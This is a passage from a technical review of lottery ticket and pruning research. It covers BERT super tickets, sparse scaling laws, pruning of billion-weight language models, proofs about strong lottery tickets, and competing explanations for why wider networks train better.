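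The table shows each super ticket's gain over its own dense model, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Gain, BERT-base | Gain, BERT-large | Weights kept, BERT-base | Weights kept, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 3.3 | 2.0 | 83% | 82% |
| MRPC | 1.3 | 2.8 | 86% | 66% |
| CoLA | 1.0 | 2.2 | 89% | 84% |
| STS-B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 86% | 77% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 93% | 79% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 93% | 90% |
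| QQP | 0.4 | 0.1 | 93% | 84% |
| MNLI | 0.0 | 0.3 | 93% | 92% |
| Average | 0.9 | 1.0 | 86.8% | 81.7% |

The average gain is almost the same at both sizes, but BERT-large achieves it with 18% of its weights pruned, compared with 13% for BERT-base. This is one of the few direct comparisons of ticket size across language models, and it suggests that larger models tolerate more pruning. However, the effect is small, and BERT-large's ticket still has nearly three times as many weights as BERT-base's, about 278 million compared with 95 million.

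Most of the gain comes from small datasets. RTE has only 276 validation examples, so a gain of 3.3 points is about nine more correct answers. Choosing the best of eight pruned models may also have contributed, since the dense model's score involved no such selection. Liang and colleagues argue that a large model overfits a small dataset and that removing unneeded heads reduces the overfitting.

They also tested random heads and the least important heads. With light pruning, the important heads beat the random ones and the full model. Their lead over the random heads disappeared with further pruning, in line with what Prasanna and colleagues had found at around half the weights. So the claim that all structured tickets win fails for light pruning, where the choice of heads matters. This pattern was stronger in BERT-large and on small tasks.

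### Training large models and pruning them afterwards

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test of size in this group in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 3 to 24 layers and hidden sizes from 256 to 1,536. Each model got the same training time, so larger models took fewer steps. They then fine-tuned the models on MNLI and SST-2 and pruned them to up to 90% sparsity, removing the smallest 15% of the weights at a time and fine-tuning briefly after each cut.

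Larger models lost less accuracy at a given sparsity. At most sizes after pruning, the most accurate model was a heavily pruned large one rather than a lightly pruned small one. Li and colleagues conclude that, for some accuracy targets, larger models contain smaller subnetworks that reach the target. This goes further than Liang and colleagues' result, where the larger model kept a smaller fraction of its weights but still kept more weights in total.

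Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't test for lottery tickets, because the pruned networks kept their trained weights instead of being reset to earlier ones and retrained. It shows that a large trained model has a good sparse version, but not that this version could have been trained alone. A network can easily have the first property without the second, as Liu, Sun and colleagues' sparse ResNet-50 did. Li and colleagues also didn't test random masks, so their results can't show whether the choice of which weights to keep matters more in larger models.

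Larger models might also have been easier to prune because their pretraining was less complete. Li and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning models from different stages of pretraining and then storing their weights at low precision. The accuracy lost to low precision depended on model size but hardly on the length of pretraining. They did not repeat the check with pruning, but the result makes incomplete pretraining a less likely explanation.

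Depth seemed to help more than width. A model with 24 layers and a hidden size of 768 beat one with 12 layers and a hidden size of 1,536 at most pruned sizes. But a Transformer layer's weight count grows with the square of its hidden size, so the wider model starts with about twice as many weights outside its embeddings and has to lose a larger share of them to reach the same size. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of sparsity.

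Rosenfeld and colleagues saw a penalty for starting with too large a model when they pruned ResNets, but Li and colleagues did not, and the amount of data may explain the difference. When Li and colleagues cut the pretraining text to 1%, their largest models overfitted and did worse than smaller ones even before pruning.

### What later work adds

Later studies support the idea of a mask that works across tasks, but by a looser standard of success. According to the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, Gan and colleagues (2022) studied models that handle both images and text. They had difficulty finding subnetworks that exactly matched the dense model's accuracy, but found some that kept 99% of it at 50% to 70% sparsity. Masks found on the pretraining tasks kept 98% at 60% sparsity and 96% at 70%. The survey also describes work by Behnke and Heafield (2020), who removed up to three-quarters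 of the attention heads from Transformer Big early in its training for translation. This suggests that heads can also be expendable in models that had no general pretraining.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a different claim, that a large enough attention layer with random weights contains a good subnetwork before any training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) judges that lottery tickets exist broadly but that nobody has turned them into a practical way to train sparse networks from the start. The BERT results fit that judgement, because even the universal mask requires a fully pretrained dense model and then several more rounds of training. It can make later fine-tuning more efficient only if developers reuse it often and their hardware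 can take advantage of scattered zeros.

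## Sparsity in billion-parameter language models

Yu and colleagues' translation model had 210 million weights, which was large for a lottery ticket experiment in 2019. Current language models have billions, and cost is the main obstacle to repeating the experiment on them.

### Twelve training runs for one ticket

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves 10.7% of them after ten rounds and 8.6% after eleven, so passing 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds. Each round needs a training run to decide what to prune, and the final ticket needs one more to test whether it works, which makes 12 full runs. Rewinding shortens the later runs only by the steps before the rewinding point. If computers could skip every removed weight, the 12 runs would take about as much computation as 4.7 dense ones, but current hardware gains little or no speed from scattered zeros. Each control, such as a random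 mask or new starting weights, adds another run.

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, which works out to about $10^{22}$ operations. Twelve such runs would take about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$.

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) write in *The Journey Matters* that the ticket search takes too much compute to be practical for current language models. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied IMP with rewinding to the pretraining of a model with at least a billion weights.

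The compute required explains this well for the largest models, but less well for models near one billion weights. Jin and colleagues pretrained a model on 144 billion tokens, starting with 1.14 billion weights. Twelve dense runs of that size would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, not much more than Xu and colleagues' single 8-billion-weight run. Fading interest is probably another reason. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* quotes Frankle as saying in 2023 that he didn't think people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area.

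### Three meanings of "ticket"

The experiments that researchers have run on large language models test other properties, though people often call these tickets as well.

| What people call a ticket | Starting weights | The other weights | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subnetwork that can train from early weights | Random, or from early in training | Removed before the subnetwork trains | A small network could have learned the task almost alone |
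| A trained model that tolerates pruning | Fully trained | Removed after training | The finished model has more weights than it needs |
| A subset of weights that is enough for fine-tuning | Fully pretrained | Kept, but frozen | Changing a few weights can adapt the model |

Only the top row corresponds to the lottery ticket hypothesis, in its original or rewinding form. Pruning during pretraining comes close because the removed weights are only partly trained. But the sparse network continues training from its current weights, so this method doesn't show that it could have trained from earlier ones.

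### Pruning during pretraining

Frantar and colleagues pruned image Transformers and T5, a family of language models, while training them on up to 1.8 billion images or 65 billion tokens. They trained each network densely for the first quarter of the steps, gradually removed the smallest weights over the next half, and trained the sparse network for the last quarter. The final networks kept between 0.66 and 42.4 million weights for images and between 1.3 and 85 million for text, at sparsities of 0%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%. One formula fits each family:

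$$L(S,N,D) = \left(a_S(1-S)^{b_S} + c_S\right) N^{-b_N} + \left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D} + c.$$

Here $L$ is the validation loss, $S$ the sparsity, $N$ the number of weights kept and $D$ the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity changes only the factor in front of $N^{-b_N}$, so its proportional effect on that term is the same for every model size and amount of data.

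To check the law on a larger model, Frantar and colleagues pruned a T5 with 2.3 billion weights to 75% sparsity. The pruned model had 6.75 times as many remaining weights as the largest language model used in the fit, and its loss was close to the law's prediction. This was their only run with a model of more than a billion weights. They also cite DeepMind's 2021 report on its Gopher language models, where the benefit of sparsity looked similar at each size.

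The law gives the size of the dense model that would match each sparse one after training on the same data. The table shows the T5 results. The last column, calculated from the other two, compares that dense model with the full network before pruning.

| Sparsity | Full network's size, as a multiple of the weights kept | Equally good dense model, as a multiple of the weights kept | Equally good dense model, as a share of the full network |
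|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.59 | 80% |
| 75% | 4 | 2.16 | 54% |
| 87.5% | 8 | 2.63 | 33% |

A sparse model therefore beats a dense one with the same number of weights, but it performs worse than the full network it came from, so it is not a matching subnetwork. The shares in the last column do not improve with size.

In absolute terms, pruning raises the loss less in larger models. The fitted constants imply that removing 75% of the weights raises the loss by about 0.115 in a language model with 85 million weights and by about 0.05 in one with 2.3 billion. A fixed tolerance could therefore make large models seem to contain matching subnetworks even when pruning had become no more efficient. The same problem arose in the widened ResNet-20s, where gaps in percentage points shrank faster than error ratios.

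Frantar and colleagues also worked out the best sparsity for a fixed number of remaining weights and a fixed training budget. They measured training length against the "Chinchilla" amount, the amount of data that gives a dense model the lowest loss for its compute. If hardware could skip zeroed weights as soon as they appeared, 50% sparsity would become the best choice for T5 at less than three times the Chinchilla training length. If the sparse run used as much compute as training the full network, 50% sparsity would become the best choice at about 70 times that length.

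The best sparsity rises slowly with more training data. In the second case, doubling the compute for T5 cuts the best density by about 14%, for example from 50% to 43%. The best sparsity is the same for small and large models trained on the same multiple of the Chinchilla amount of data. That amount grows with model size, so a T5 model with ten times as many remaining weights needs about 16 times as much data before the same sparsity is best.

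Unequal training can make sparsity look better than it is. The chip company Cerebras reported in 2022 that a sparse GPT-style model had an advantage equivalent to a roughly fivefold increase in size, but the sparse model had trained on over five times as much data as the dense one. Frantar and colleagues' law predicts a similar outcome without any special benefit from the sparse network. It gives a loss of 1.48 for a model with 200 million remaining weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 1.54 for a dense model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens.

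### The average number of weights

Jin and colleagues propose a simpler law. They use the standard formula for dense language models but replace the number of weights with its average over training, $\bar N$:

$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

They fitted it to 30 language models that started with 58 to 468 million weights and ended at 0% to 80% sparsity. Its predictions of the loss were off by 0.016 on average. They call their method iterative magnitude pruning, but it never returns weights to earlier values.

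In a larger test, they pruned a model that started with 1.14 billion weights to 50% sparsity and compared it with a dense model of the same average size. The paper reports perplexities of 2.44 for the sparse model and 2.46 for the dense one, though these values look like losses. Average scores on four standard benchmarks were 42.42% for the sparse model and 42.45% for the dense one. The dense model finished with 1.34 times as many weights as the sparse model.

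At 80% sparsity, the model's average size over training is about 40% of its starting size, so the final model performs like a dense model twice its size. Frantar and colleagues' formula gives 2.3 times at the same sparsity, so the two laws roughly agree.

If loss depends on the average number of weights during training, a sparse model does well because it was larger earlier, and we need not suppose that pruning found a special subnetwork. Training a ticket alone would test this. The ticket has the same number of weights almost throughout, so under Jin and colleagues' law it should reach the same loss as a small dense model, whereas under the lottery ticket hypothesis it should match the full network. These predictions are far apart at 80% sparsity, and one set of IMP runs on a model with a few hundred million weights could help decide between them. However, the law may not apply to tickets,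 because Jin and colleagues fitted it to networks that all began dense.

Their search for a good pruning schedule does show that early dense training helps. They tried more than 80 combinations of schedule, sparsity and training length. With models of 162 million weights, spending a quarter of the compute on dense training before pruning gave a lower loss than spending none or half in seven of eight settings. This fits the need for rewinding in deep image networks. About 5% of training was enough in ResNet-50, but the steps tested here are too coarse to show whether 1% or 5% would have been enough.

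A more recent experiment hints that sparse training gets harder as models grow. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) describes pretraining Llama-3 models with 1 and 7 billion weights under 2:4 sparsity, a pattern that keeps two of every four neighbouring values and that some Nvidia chips can speed up. Sparse training slightly worsened the results, so the best recipe mixed in dense steps. The smaller model needed one dense step for each sparse step, and the larger needed 3.5. This evidence is weak because the experiment covered only two sizes and applied sparsity to the values passed between layers as well as to the weights.

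### The same mask with new weights

Xu and colleagues came closest to a ticket control at the scale of current models. They pretrained a Llama-3.1 network with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights, and trained the pruned network on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the same pruned network from new random weights on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion.

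They used several pruning methods. Wanda ranks each weight by its magnitude multiplied by the typical size of its input. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove so that each layer's output changes as little as possible, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Other methods removed whole layers or channels, leaving a smaller dense network. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

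| What pruning leaves | Trained weights, 50 billion more tokens | New weights, 50 billion tokens | New weights, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda mask | 68.1% (8.37) | 61.6% (10.66) | 67.2% (8.57) |
| SparseGPT mask | 67.5% (8.44) | 61.9% (10.47) | 66.3% (8.59) |
| Wanda mask, 2:4 pattern | 66.7% (9.15) | 61.5% (10.55) | 66.2% (8.60) |
| SparseGPT mask, 2:4 pattern | 66.7% (8.90) | 62.1% (10.54) | 67.1% (8.65) |
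| Dense, fewer channels | 66.3% (9.01) | 59.9% (11.17) | 67.5% (8.69) |
| Dense, fewer layers | 64.4% (9.41) | 60.7% (10.77) | 66.2% (9.01) |

With 50 billion tokens, the trained weights lead by about six points under the two unrestricted masks. The lead falls to 0.9 and 1.2 points when the new weights get 250 billion tokens. Those leads are about 1.5 and 2 standard errors, based on the benchmarks' sampling error, and each comes from a single run. The trained weights also have better perplexity. Xu and colleagues conclude that individual weights carry knowledge that extra training does not fully replace, while longer training can make up for pruning whole layers or channels. That is plausible, but the remaining advantage is small.

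This experiment is evidence about whether a trained model can be pruned, because the surviving weights came from the end of pretraining. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to the lottery ticket hypothesis and the difficulty of training a fixed sparse network from new weights. But they did not test the network's original starting weights or weights from early in pretraining. If they had saved a copy of the early weights, one more run with the same mask could have directly tested rewinding at 8 billion weights, at least for one-shot pruning.

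The new-weight runs also give a rough test of width at equal weight count. All six networks in the table have about 4.5 billion weights, but the masked ones keep the full depth and width. The masked networks have lower perplexity than the dense ones after both training lengths. However, their margin over the network with fewer channels is small by 250 billion tokens, and that network has the highest accuracy. Golubeva and colleagues saw a similar benefit from extra width in image networks. Here the masks came from a trained model, and without a random mask for comparison, the effect of width can't be separated from the effect of which weights the mask keeps. The masked networks ran no faster than the full 8-billion-weight model on Xu and colleagues' hardware.

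### Pruning a finished model

Testing how much of a trained model can be removed in one step takes less compute. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest pretrained weights all at once and then fine-tuned the model on each task. They define essential sparsity as the point beyond which even a little more pruning lowers performance by more than 1%.

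The tests covered BERT-base and three of Meta's OPT language models, which have 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Usually, about 30% to 50% of the weights could be removed without a significant loss in performance. For the largest OPT model, this was about 40%, or more than 500 million weights.

According to Jaiswal and colleagues, the limit on pruning depends on the task, not the model's size. On RTE, performance dropped sharply at about 60% sparsity for BERT-base and at 40% for OPT-1.3B, which is more than ten times larger. This is good evidence against a simple rule that larger models tolerate more pruning, but it does not isolate the effect of size, since BERT and OPT also differ in design and pretraining. OPT-125M is about the same size as BERT-base and tolerated less pruning on every task. A 1% drop on RTE is also hard to distinguish from noise, because 1% of its validation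 set is fewer than three examples.

Jaiswal and colleagues then compared these one-step masks with masks from the full IMP loop on BERT-base and an image Transformer. They found no significant difference in performance below 50% sparsity. IMP did better at higher sparsities, where its masks could adapt to each task. Chen and colleagues had already found IMP better on small BERT tasks at 50%, so the sparsity at which IMP starts to do better probably depends on the amount of fine-tuning data.

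The masks had a cosine similarity above 96% at sparsities from 10% to 40%. For two masks of equal density, cosine similarity is the share of kept weights they have in common, so unrelated masks would score 90% at 10% sparsity and 60% at 40%. A score of 96% means that the masks share 64% of their removed weights at 10% sparsity and 94% at 40%. This overlap is far above chance but, as with Chen and colleagues' BERT masks, hardly surprising when both masks start from the same pretrained weights.

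The amount of pretraining data may also matter. Jaiswal and colleagues pretrained BERT-base for 50,000 steps on 60% to 100% of a collection of books. The number of weights they counted as zero rose suddenly at around step 22,000 to 25,000 with the three largest datasets and step 40,000 with the two smallest. Models trained on more data also kept more of their performance after pruning. Under Frantar and colleagues' law, the best sparsity also increases with more data, although the law measures something different.

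Jaiswal and colleagues tested pruned versions of Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, on exam questions without fine-tuning them. This model too lost little accuracy under light pruning, and SparseGPT allowed heavier pruning than removing the smallest weights. Frantar and Alistarh, who developed SparseGPT, had reported that pruning without retraining gets easier as models grow. Frantar and colleagues think this probably reflects how well large trained models withstand small disturbances, since a model can become more robust without its sparse versions performing better for their size.

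Choosing which weights to keep still matters in a model with 70 billion weights. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) compares pruning methods on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, at sparsities from 50% to 75%. The methods rank in the same order at all three sizes. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged and does worse than SparseGPT, which adjusts them. At 65% sparsity, choosing a better mask without adjusting the surviving weights closes 68%, 78% and 67% of that gap in the three models, respectively. The benefit shows no trend with size, though the result concerns only models that were already trained.

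### Random subsets for fine-tuning

The choice of which weights to train seems to matter much less when the rest are kept. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Adewuyi and colleagues trained a random set of weights and froze the others at their pretrained values.

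The experiments used models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, trained on mathematics problems, and a version of the smaller one trained to sort names alphabetically. Training only a random 1% of the weights matched or beat training the whole model in nearly all runs, across 20 different random sets. The sets overlapped only as much as chance would predict, with a Jaccard score of about 0.005. Training only the first or last layer did worse than training a random 1%.

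They then reduced the trainable share, using five random sets at each level.

| Trainable share | Weights trained, 0.5 billion model | Weights trained, 1.5 billion model | Result compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 million | 15 million | Similar or better |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 770,000 | Similar, sometimes slightly worse |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 150,000 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 15,000 | Training collapses |

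Both models stop training well when the share of trainable weights drops from 0.05% to 0.01%, so there is no sign that the required share falls with model size. But the test could easily have missed a fall, because these two shares differ by a factor of five and the model sizes by only a factor of three. If about 200,000 trainable weights were enough at either size, the required share would be 0.04% in the smaller model and 0.013% in the larger. Both values lie between the tested shares, so the table would look the same. The two models also had different mathematics training sets.

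These results are weak evidence for or against the lottery ticket hypothesis. The final model still depends mostly on the frozen weights and is as large as before. By contrast, removing random weights from BERT badly damaged it. If almost any random 1% of the weights works, there is no winning subset to find. The experiment is better evidence that pretraining leaves a model easy to adjust.

Adewuyi and colleagues explain this by arguing that each reinforcement learning update changes the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions, which a large enough random set of weights can reproduce. They collected the gradients, which give the direction of each update, from 150 training steps of the smaller model and estimated that about 44 directions captured most of the variation. The estimate could not have exceeded 150, the number of gradients, so a longer run might give a higher number.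 It is also unclear why 49,000 trainable weights should be too few to cover 44 directions. Adewuyi and colleagues expect larger models to have even more spare capacity for this kind of training, but they tested none above 1.5 billion weights.

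## Theories of why width should help

Many researchers expect a wider network to do better because it contains more good subnetworks. Theorists have proved a version of this for untrained random networks. It is more doubtful whether this explains the success of networks trained by gradient descent.

### Accurate subnetworks without training

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that is accurate before any training. Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured this in 2019, after finding such subnetworks with a method called edge-popup. Edge-popup gives each weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores. Training adjusts the scores and leaves the weights frozen at their random values. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts that the group found an untrained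 subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

The proofs take a smaller target network, which may be a trained one, and show that, with high probability, some mask brings the random network's output within $\epsilon$ of the target's for all inputs up to a certain size. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such proof, for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the width required, and *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth* (Burkholz, 2022) removed most of the extra depth. The table gives the size of random network that each proof needs for a target of width $d$ and depth $l$, leaving out constants and the allowed probability of failure.

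| Proof | Width of the random network | Depth of the random network |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | $d^5 l^2/\epsilon^2$ | $2l$ |
| Pensia and colleagues | $d\log(dl/\epsilon)$ | $2l$ |
| Burkholz | $d\log(dl/\epsilon)$ | $l+1$ |

For a target with three layers of 100 units and an error of 0.01, the first formula gives nearly $10^{15}$ units per layer and the second about 1,000.

The improvement comes from a better way of approximating a single weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.50 and the random network has six numbers to replace it with: 0.83, −0.57, 0.17, −0.34, 0.62 and −0.93. Keeping only the closest, 0.62, leaves an error of 0.12. Getting within $\epsilon$ this way takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ numbers. Pensia and colleagues instead keep several numbers and add them up. Here 0.83 and −0.34 add up to 0.49, an error of 0.01. Six numbers have 64 subsets and each extra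 number doubles the count, so about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ numbers are enough. Choosing the best subset is known as the subset-sum problem.

Each of these numbers is the product of two weights on a path through an extra unit in the network, which is why the first two proofs double the depth. Because ReLU units block negative values, separate groups of paths handle positive and negative inputs.

Pensia and colleagues also proved that a two-layer random network needs a width of at least order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ to approximate every target of width $d$, because a smaller one has too few possible masks. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization*, avoided this limit by repeatedly redrawing the removed weights while choosing the mask. With enough redraws, twice the target's width is sufficient, because the method tests many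 random values without storing them all at once.

Kumar and Natale restate the result in terms of the number of weights in *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025). A random network with $m$ weights can imitate, to within an error of $\epsilon$, any target network with up to about $m/\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ weights. For an error of 0.01, the target can have roughly a seventh as many weights as the random network, ignoring constant factors.

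### Existence and search

These proofs do not show that IMP or gradient descent finds the subnetwork. To test their construction, Pensia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 397,000 weights, then used a solver to approximate each weight separately. The copy kept the original accuracy of 97.19%, but it used 3.7 million random numbers and took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The solver also required the trained weights as input, so the method could not replace training.

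Malach and colleagues point out that no efficient method can find the best subnetwork for every dataset, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Such a method would also find the best two-layer network for any data, which is hard in general. This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training often works well despite similar results, so a method without this guarantee could still be useful.

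IMP also has a different aim, since its tickets only have to train well. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate IMP's masks are without training. They used a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and small pictures of clothing in ten categories. After each method chose a mask, they restored the original random weights and measured accuracy, averaged over three sets of starting weights.

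| Mask | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Accuracy at 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| IMP | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Edge-popup | 77.7% | 60.6% |

IMP's masks perform far better than random masks on untrained weights, although IMP does not select for this. At 95% sparsity, they perform about as well as edge-popup's masks. So an IMP mask holds a good deal of information about the task, gained from the training runs that produced it.

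A practical difficulty with edge-popup is that the user has to set the density of every layer. Christopherson and colleagues calculate that even a three-layer network with 950 weights has over 18 million combinations of layer densities. Their method, double-scoring, sets these densities automatically by adding a second set of scores, attached to no weights, that compete with the first. At 90% sparsity, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy, almost the same as edge-popup. Its larger leads in their main comparison come partly from keeping more weights than edge-popup did.

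Chijiwa and colleagues ran the closest thing to a width sweep for untrained subnetworks. They varied three convolutional networks from a quarter to twice their normal width on CIFAR-10, and compared edge-popup with and without redrawing the removed weights. Redrawing helped at every width, and the gains were large at half the normal width or less. This fits the theory, since a narrow random network has few weights to combine.

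### The more-tickets conjecture

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They said they had not tested this, but others have often repeated it as a finding. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) lists 40 passages from papers, slides and websites that use or encourage the idea, including four from Frankle and Carbin's own paper.

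One of these passages comes from a 2020 forum post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked whether the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests that networks will keep improving as they get larger. Kokotajlo described a random network as containing a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, which training strengthens while damping the others. He later expressed doubts about this reading, with good reason. IMP experiments show that some subnetworks train well alone, and the strong-ticket proofs show that random networks contain accurate ones, but neither result shows that training a whole network works by strengthening one of its subnetworks.

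Even if training did work this way, the benefit of scale would depend on how ticket quality is distributed, which the conjecture does not specify. If quality followed a bell curve, the best of a million independent tickets would be only about 1.5 times as far above average as the best of a thousand. If a few rare tickets were vastly better than the rest, larger networks would gain much more.

### Making winning tickets fail

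The lottery comparison holds only if one winning ticket is enough, whatever the rest of the network does. Martinelli and colleagues tested this by training networks with four hidden units to imitate another network of the same size. Seven of 100 random starts reached essentially zero error, and these became the winning tickets. They then added one unit with random weights to each winning start and trained again, repeating this with 30 different units per ticket. Only about 65% of the five-unit networks succeeded.

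They also took IMP tickets from Conv-6, a small convolutional network, and restored some of the removed connections, with weights chosen to make the ticket's first training step point as far as possible in the wrong direction. They then trained the networks normally. Accuracy fell at nearly every sparsity. When they gave the restored connections ordinary random values instead, the networks did as well as the tickets or slightly better.

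The first of these Conv-6 results disproves the claim that a winning ticket always guarantees success. But the test with random values is more relevant to the effect of width, since nobody widens a network with weights designed to make it fail, and the tickets still performed well on that test. The tiny network provides stronger evidence against the conjecture, because ordinary random units were enough to cause failures there. However, that experiment used a very strict standard of success, and a near miss might not matter in an image classifier.

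Martinelli and colleagues next checked whether failures become rarer as fast as the number of tickets grows. If tickets are independent and one is enough, the chance that a network fails should be at most

$$p_0^{\,N},$$

where $p_0$ is the chance that one ticket fails and $N$ is the number of tickets. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 90% of four-unit networks fail. A seven-unit network contains 35 groups of four units, so it should fail at most 2.5% of the time. Counting sets of connections instead gives 455 tickets in a network of only five units, which should then almost never fail. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven, and the failure rate fell far more slowly than either count predicts.

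Tickets that share units are not independent, and even tickets with no shared units affect each other's training through the network's output. The measured rates fell between two more modest predictions, one based on counting only tickets with no units in common and the other on each unit having its own chance of learning a feature. The second resembles Edelman and colleagues' account of lucky units, so some form of the lottery idea may hold if a ticket is a single unit.

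Even though the conjecture fails, IMP's tickets can work because IMP chooses them after dense training, when the weights it removes are near zero. If the surrounding weights had disrupted a promising subnetwork, IMP would not have chosen it.

### Ways out of bad minima

Martinelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although much better solutions exist elsewhere. If we split one hidden unit of a network at such a minimum into two copies, with the same incoming weights and the outgoing weights divided between them, the network still computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. But the copies' weights can now change independently, and Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that splitting a unit this way generally turns the minimum into saddle points, which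 have at least one downhill direction. Martinelli and colleagues call these directions escape dimensions.

In their example, a network with three hidden units got stuck in a minimum while learning to imitate one with four. They restarted it with one unit split into two nearly identical copies. It followed almost the same path towards the old minimum, but then the copies separated and the network recovered the four-unit network's weights. An extra unit does not always lead to full recovery. In another example, a five-unit network escaped its old minimum but settled in a better one that was still imperfect.

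They also trained 50 networks at each of several widths to imitate a digit classifier with 30 hidden units. Good solutions were rare in the narrower networks and became more common with width. A count of the regions created by splitting units also suggests that width helps, since perfect solutions start to outnumber the inherited saddles at about 1.5 times the width the task requires. Martinelli and colleagues caution that such a count does not give the probability of reaching a good solution.

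This account seems to explain better than ticket counting why wide dense networks are easy to train. But Martinelli and colleagues leave aside accuracy on new data, which most lottery ticket experiments measure.

### Averaging many tickets

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, suggest that a wide network uses many tickets at once. They trained networks with one hidden layer to compute $y = x^2$, with 1,000 random starts at each width from 10 to 50 units. With a smooth version of ReLU, the median squared error fell in proportion to 1/width. In two-unit networks, the runs formed several groups by error, and they used the term "lottery tickets" for the group with the lowest error.

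Their explanation is the same as for averaging repeated measurements. Suppose a network contains $n$ tickets and ticket $i$ makes an error $e_i(x)$. If the errors are unrelated and the output layer gives ticket $i$ a share $a_i$, with the shares adding up to 1, the squared error is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2\,|e_i|^2 .$$

If the tickets are equally good, the best choice is $a_i = 1/n$, which divides the error of a single ticket by $n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to width, the error falls as 1/width. Errors that all the tickets share do not average out, so the improvement eventually stops.

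Liu and Tegmark now preface the paper with a warning that "the theory in this paper is questionable", though they stand by the experiments. One of their tests compares a network with two independent networks of half its width. At widths of 2 and 4, the single network does better than the averaging formula predicts for the pair, while at 20 and 40 there is little difference. The agreement at the larger widths supports averaging only indirectly, because they calculated the pair's error from the formula instead of averaging real outputs.

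Liu and Tegmark also extend the idea to language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of weights grows as width cubed, and the loss should fall as the number of weights to the power −1/3. Hoffmann and colleagues had measured an exponent of −0.34. The match is striking, but Liu and Tegmark acknowledge that it may be a coincidence, and fitting a one-variable curve is a much simpler task than modeling language.

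### Replacing crowded units

*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), starts from the fact that the units in a layer have no fixed order. It treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. In a very wide layer, many points lie close together, so a few of them, each counted more heavily, can replace a whole cluster. They are chosen so that the averages of the coordinates, of their squares and products, and so on up to power $k$, stay the same.

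Wang and colleagues prove that a layer of $d$ units, each with $m$ coordinates, can shrink to about

$$d' = O\!\left(\log^m \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

units while its output after training changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The small network has to scale each unit's gradient to allow for its extra importance. They call this the dynamical lottery ticket hypothesis, because the small network follows the same course of training as the large one. It differs from the original hypothesis in that the method removes whole units and rescales the others. The surviving units are also a representative sample of the layer, with no need for any of them to be lucky.

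The proof assumes that the weights are bounded and that the trained network's output depends very smoothly on its starting weights. It also treats $m$ as fixed while the layer widens. In a deep network, widening one layer gives the units in the next layer more incoming weights, so $m$ grows too. Wang and colleagues expect each layer to remain compressible but do not establish the rate.

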